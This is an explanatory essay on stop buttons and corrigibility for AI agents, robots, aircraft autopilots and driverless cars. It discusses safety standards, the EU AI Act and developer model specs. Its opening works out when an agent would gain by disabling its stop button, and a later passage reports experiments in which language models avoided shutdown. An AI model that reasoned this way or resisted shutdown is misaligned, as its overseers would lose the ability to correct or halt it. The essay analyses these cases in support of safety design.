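cost of override = chance of an intervention × what the intervention would cost the goal

A stop hinders an agent's goal, whether that goal is to make paperclips or to cure disease. An agent trying to limit the setback can make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge or remove them, and it will compare how much each option would hinder its goal with how much complying would.

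Suppose a robot has a 0.1 chance of being stopped, and a stop would reduce its utility by 50, so its expected loss is 5. Disabling the button at a loss of 3 is worthwhile if the method always works, but not if it works only half the time, because it then saves 2.5 on average. If the chance of a stop falls to 0.02, the expected loss is only 1, and neither method is worthwhile. Clark's calculation also includes the risk that an attempt to disable the button will provoke more interventions.

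For the mug, this suggests a stop that pauses the arm and lets it resume without losing its work, and a button that is hard for the robot to reach. These measures deter tampering but don't guarantee obedience. The robot makes the comparison using its own estimates, so it has more reason to tamper if it overestimates how often people will stop it. Clark's argument doesn't apply to agents with Thornley's incomplete preferences, because no single scale of value describes what they want.

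### The case against unconditional obedience

Thorstad doubts that an agent should accept every shutdown request. The requirement in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* applies in specified circumstances, above all when the agent's actions would lead to human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In those circumstances, the agent should shut down when asked and not try to prevent the request. Thorstad also drops the rule against encouraging a shutdown, because an agent about to cause a disaster should perhaps encourage people to shut it down.

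The argument distinguishes what an agent wants in general from what it wants after a request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working but prefer to stop once somebody asks, because it cares about human wishes and because an urgent request is evidence of danger. Thornley's theorem doesn't rule out such agents, since it covers only agents that don't care whether they have tampered with the button.

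Thorstad also thinks the experimental evidence of resistance is weaker than it looks. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Asking the models to comply reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a later test by a Google DeepMind team, three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers explained how to carry out the shutdown. These results suggest that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, though Thorstad notes that the task involved no serious harm.

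Unconditional obedience can be harmful. An agent that cut all power on command could drop the coffee, and one that managed an electricity network could cause a blackout. But if the agent decides when to obey, a mistaken agent will ignore the people trying to correct it. The robot that attributed repeated pushes to randomness would do the same with an urgent request, and Carey's faulty agent would calculate that there was no danger.

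Designers can solve much of this problem by fixing in advance how the agent stops, without letting it decide whether to stop. For example, a robot arm can lower a full mug to the nearest clear surface but freeze if the mug is empty. That choice depends on a sensor reading, not on the robot's opinion of the person. It would still go wrong if the sensor failed, but engineers can test a sensor more easily than a robot's judgement of people.

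### When the agent is wrong about the person

The proposals differ in what they need to be true before the agent will accept a stop.

| Approach | Can a wrong model of the person make the agent resist? | What else the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Switch Game | Yes | Enough uncertainty about the objective |
| Shutdown tied to circumstances | Yes, if the agent judges the circumstances | A correct view of the danger |
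| Utility indifference | No | Another way to make helpers obey and to prevent self-triggered stops |
| Causal indifference | No | A correct definition of shutting down |
| Safe interruptibility | No | A suitable learning rule and enough exploration |
| Incomplete preferences | No | Training that actually produces them |
| Corrigibility Transformation | No | Some cost to tampering, and a list of actions that create unsafe helpers |

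The approaches marked "no" make the agent's payoffs, preferences or learning rule independent of why the person pressed the button, but none of them ensures that the person presses it at the right time. Hudson suggests that the agent's original goal could include keeping people informed and making shutdown harmless, but this relies on a goal that may be wrong. Causal indifference is fully instructable only if an agent that doesn't try to influence the request also happens to keep the person vigilant.

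Carey and Everitt list methods that might help without full knowledge of a person's values. Designers could train an agent to explain the consequences of its plans, have other AI systems debate those plans, or examine the agent's internal workings for signs of lying. Penalizing the agent for large or irreversible effects would make it safer to stop partway through a task. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because their proof requires the person to be vigilant every time. The arm, for example, could explain its plan by warning people that the coffee is boiling before it moves the mug, since nobody can tell that by looking at the button.

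## Which interventions do standards, laws and developers already make binding?

Factory machines have had binding stops for decades. The stop button usually acts on the power supply or a separate safety circuit, so it works even if the software that plans the machine's movements is wrong. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, sets the basic requirements.

### Emergency stops on machines

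According to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard, a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times, override the machine's other functions and stay in force until someone deliberately resets it. The reset must not restart the machine, so a person has to give a separate start command.

An impedance-controlled arm goes back to its path as soon as the person lets go, but an arm halted by its emergency stop stays still even after the person walks away. Resetting the button only allows the arm to be restarted.

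The 1996 edition of the standard limits the override by requiring that the stop not impair anything designed to release trapped people (ISO, 1996). For example, pressing the button shouldn't make it impossible to move a robot arm that has pinned someone against a counter.

Stopping can also mean different things. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories.

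| Category | What the machine does | What could happen to the mug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | The brakes clamp and the coffee may spill |
| 1 | Slows under power, then cuts the power | The arm comes to rest smoothly and locks |
| 2 | Slows under power and keeps the power on | The motors hold the mug still |

Only the first two qualify as emergency stops, because in category 2 a fault could still set the arm moving.

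The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Association for Advancing Automation's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) announced the standard's first major revision since 2011. The revision adds a "normal stop", which IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, says the robot should make safely, for instance without dropping its load, and which is meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. However, ISO's *Robotics* (2025) limits the part of the standard that covers the robot itself to industrial use and excludes household, service and medical robots, so it would not cover an arm that carries coffee in someone's kitchen.

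ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but the EU's Machinery Regulation is binding. The regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) requires some movable guards to send a stop command whenever they are open. This applies whether somebody opened the guard to prevent an accident or leaned on it by mistake. If part of a protective device fails or is missing, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. On platforms that lift people, the controls on board override all others except the emergency stop.

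If a machine can learn and change its own behaviour, the regulation also requires that people be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. For autonomous mobile machines, it adds a supervisor, who according to Computer & Automation's *Forced to act* must be able to stop and restart the machine safely or move it to a safe position.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies a similar idea to software, including systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with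 the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The reasons given in the amendment's text on EUR-Lex are delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) incorporates the amendment into the act.

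The amendment moves AI-enabled machines out of most of the AI Act and requires the European Commission to add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation. Those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot whose AI counts as high-risk should then face rules similar to those in Article 14, but their exact wording will depend on the Commission.

Article 14 places duties on companies but doesn't explain how to build a system that has no reason to avoid its stop button. It would still be hard to argue that a system that can disable the button meets the requirement.

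### What developers ask of language models

A developer can always cut the power to the computers that run a language model. Making the model itself accept a stop is harder, because developers have to train it to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the behaviour they aim for.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should not undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object by raising concerns, proposing an alternative or declining to take part in a task, but it must not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. When its overseers disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say. Claude should be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic.

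Under the constitution, Claude should also stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It should still not resist being shut down, even by the thief.

OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version) ranks the sources of instructions and places the developers who build on the model above its users. A later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank, so a user who says "stop" cancels their own earlier request. The model may push back if it thinks a user is making a mistake, but should respect the user's final decision. The document also forbids the model to adopt goals of its own, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown.

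Both documents allow a model to argue against an intervention but not to evade it, though they treat a stop differently. Anthropic gives the ability to shut Claude down special protection, ranking it above Claude's own ethical judgement. OpenAI mostly ranks a user's "stop" as an ordinary instruction, so a developer's instruction could in principle outrank it. This could matter to someone trying to halt an agent that a business has told to finish every order.

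Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. In the shutdown experiments that Thorstad discusses, one model usually resisted even when told to comply. With a published rule, readers can tell whether such behaviour was a failure or what the developer intended.

### Nagoya and the override that depended on the mode

An override can work in most situations but fail when it is needed. On the A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994, pushing hard on the control column did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode.

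The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, but by then it had set the stabiliser, the movable surface at the tail, steeply nose-up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Giving control back to the crew was not enough, because the aircraft was already badly out of balance.

In an earlier incident in 1991, an Interflug A310 approaching Moscow pitched up and down for more than six minutes and stalled four times after its pilots and autopilot worked against each other. Everyone survived. By September 1993, Airbus was offering a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied enough force to the control column in go-around mode. China Airlines had judged the modification not urgent and had not yet installed it on the aircraft that crashed.

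In early May 1994, about a week after the crash, Taiwan's aviation authority ordered the airline to modify its flight control computers and give its pilots extra training. The later recommendation was that pilots should always be able to take over safely by applying force to the control column, whatever mode the autopilot is in.

The required force must still be high enough to prevent accidental disconnections. A binding override must also clearly signal when someone has used it, because a crew can miss an accidental disconnection, as happened in the Everglades.

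### Waymo and the patrol cars

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV did so mainly because Waymo cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, including one incident involving three cars on US Route 101. A car's apparent attempt to get past a highway patrol traffic break also contributed.

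In a traffic break, officers slow and hold vehicles behind their patrol cars while somebody clears a hazard. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes one on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where officers were clearing debris when a driverless Waymo reached the line of stopped cars. The Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers moved their cars to close the gap, and the Waymo went back into line. The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, and Potter found no report of a citation.

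Potter dates the incident to Friday 6 November, but Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, says a camera caught it on Tuesday, which would be 10 November. More importantly, none of these reports explains how the car's software interpreted the patrol cars. It may have detected a police order and searched for a way past, or it may have classified the patrol cars as ordinary slow traffic. A rule to obey police would help in the first case, but in the second the car would still break the rule because its software hadn't detected a police order.

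In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger describes an earlier incident, in May, when a Waymo drove through cones into a construction zone and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo", but the Waymo kept going until it had left the freeway. The report doesn't establish whether the Waymo's software registered the shouting as an order.

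The DMV requires Waymo to show that its cars can safely detect, as well as respond to, construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Chen (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that a recall followed.

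### The price of false alarms

A binding stop makes an agent obey presses that it might have correctly recognised as accidents. Suppose people press a robot's stop button 100 times, only five presses are real corrections, and each needless stop has a penalty of 1. A robot that obeys every press has a total penalty of 95, however serious the real corrections are.

A second robot screens the presses first. Its filter is about as accurate as Lippi and colleagues' contact classifier was with new people, so it ignores 70% of the accidents but also 15% of the real corrections.

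| Penalty for ignoring a real correction | Total if the robot obeys every press | Total if it screens them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 36 |
| 100 | 95 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 779 |

Screening interventions is better when mistakes do little harm, which supports letting a robot interpret ordinary pushes, but stops should be binding when a missed correction could cause serious harm. A more accurate filter would justify screening in more cases, but designers would have to trust its accuracy in the situations where the robot might be wrong.

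False alarms also affect people's behaviour. If each emergency stop halts a production line for an hour, workers may hesitate to press the button, or may disconnect it. The "normal stop" helps because people can pause the robot without using the emergency system. Protecting the button from accidental contact also helps, as long as someone in a hurry can still press it.

### Who may give the order

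Anyone close enough to see a danger can press a factory emergency stop, including a visitor who has never operated the machine. Checking identity would delay the stop and might exclude the only person who had noticed the problem.

If anyone can press the stop button, a child may press it for fun, and a stranger may press it to stop someone else's work. For a robot arm holding a mug, the damage is usually small enough to accept. A harder case is the self-driving car carrying a toddler, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used to argue against unconditional obedience. One answer is to make the passenger's button pull the car over at the next safe place instead of halting it in its lane, so that a toddler who presses it can do much less harm.

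Remote orders need stricter limits than buttons on a machine. Somebody who presses a button has to be there and usually stops only that machine, but a forged message could stop thousands of cars and block the streets that ambulances need. Systems that accept remote orders should therefore verify the sender.

California has set up a restricted channel of this kind. Under its 2026 rules, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, Sierra Daily News reports. The officials send the request to the manufacturer, which must direct its fleet within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

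Two minutes is fast for clearing a neighbourhood around a fire, but too slow when a car is edging into a gap between patrol cars. The officers on Interstate 280 had to give their order by positioning their vehicles. Anyone could imitate a roadblock, so a car that stops for one may be obeying a fake order. Stopping briefly and asking a remote operator would usually be safer than driving through, though it could also help a robber trap the passengers.

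### Stopping in a safe state

Stopping a machine can be dangerous. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, points out that an unbraked vertical axis can drop after its compressed air is shut off. A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. If a surgical robot loses power with an instrument inside a patient, the surgeon could be unable to remove the instrument.

Designers usually deal with this by defining a safe state in advance. For a car, that might mean stopping on the hard shoulder, and for a surgical robot it might mean holding still while the surgeon takes over. The Machinery Regulation allows some circuits to stay connected after the power is cut, for example to hold parts in place, if the manufacturer protects the operator. Lifts that serve fixed landings must not slow so sharply when stopping that they harm the people inside. ISO 13850 excludes machines on which an emergency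 stop would not reduce the risk.

A slower stop gives the agent more time to make mistakes. A car looking for a safe place to pull over is still driving, and the software choosing the place may be the software people want to stop. The agent could also keep finding reasons why no place was safe enough. Engineers can limit these risks with a deadline and a simple fallback, such as braking in the lane with the hazard lights on if the car hasn't left the road in time. They can also assign the manoeuvre to a separate system that doesn't depend on the main planner.

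Even a well-defined safe state depends on the situation. The arm can lower a mug to the counter, but not if a child has just put their hand there. So the person may need two controls, one that freezes the arm immediately and one that makes it put the mug down.

### Binding the stop but not the start

Designers can accept orders to stop from almost anyone and reserve orders to start for people with authority, because stopping usually reduces what an agent can do, while starting gives it new ways to cause harm. The Machinery Regulation gives the stop control priority over the start controls, and ISO 13850 requires a deliberate reset and then a separate start after an emergency stop. Anthropic's constitution similarly asks Claude to examine requests that unlock a behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

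The asymmetry also limits the damage from a stolen or forged order. An attacker who can only stop the arm can prevent a delivery, but can't make the arm throw hot coffee at somebody. The agent can also refuse a harmful order to start, even though it must obey every order to stop.

However, some binding orders require movement. A driverless car inside an emergency zone in California must drive out of it. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so when a pilot applies force to the control column, the autopilot must release control. For these cases, designers can specify a small set of permitted responses in advance, such as leaving an area by a legal route.

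An order to "stop checking for people" would remove a protection and make the arm more dangerous, even though it contains the word "stop". ISO 13850 addresses the equivalent problem in machines by requiring that the emergency stop must not impair other protective measures. An agent can apply the same principle by treating an order as a binding stop only if it halts the agent's own activity, and by requiring proper authority for any order that switches off a safeguard.
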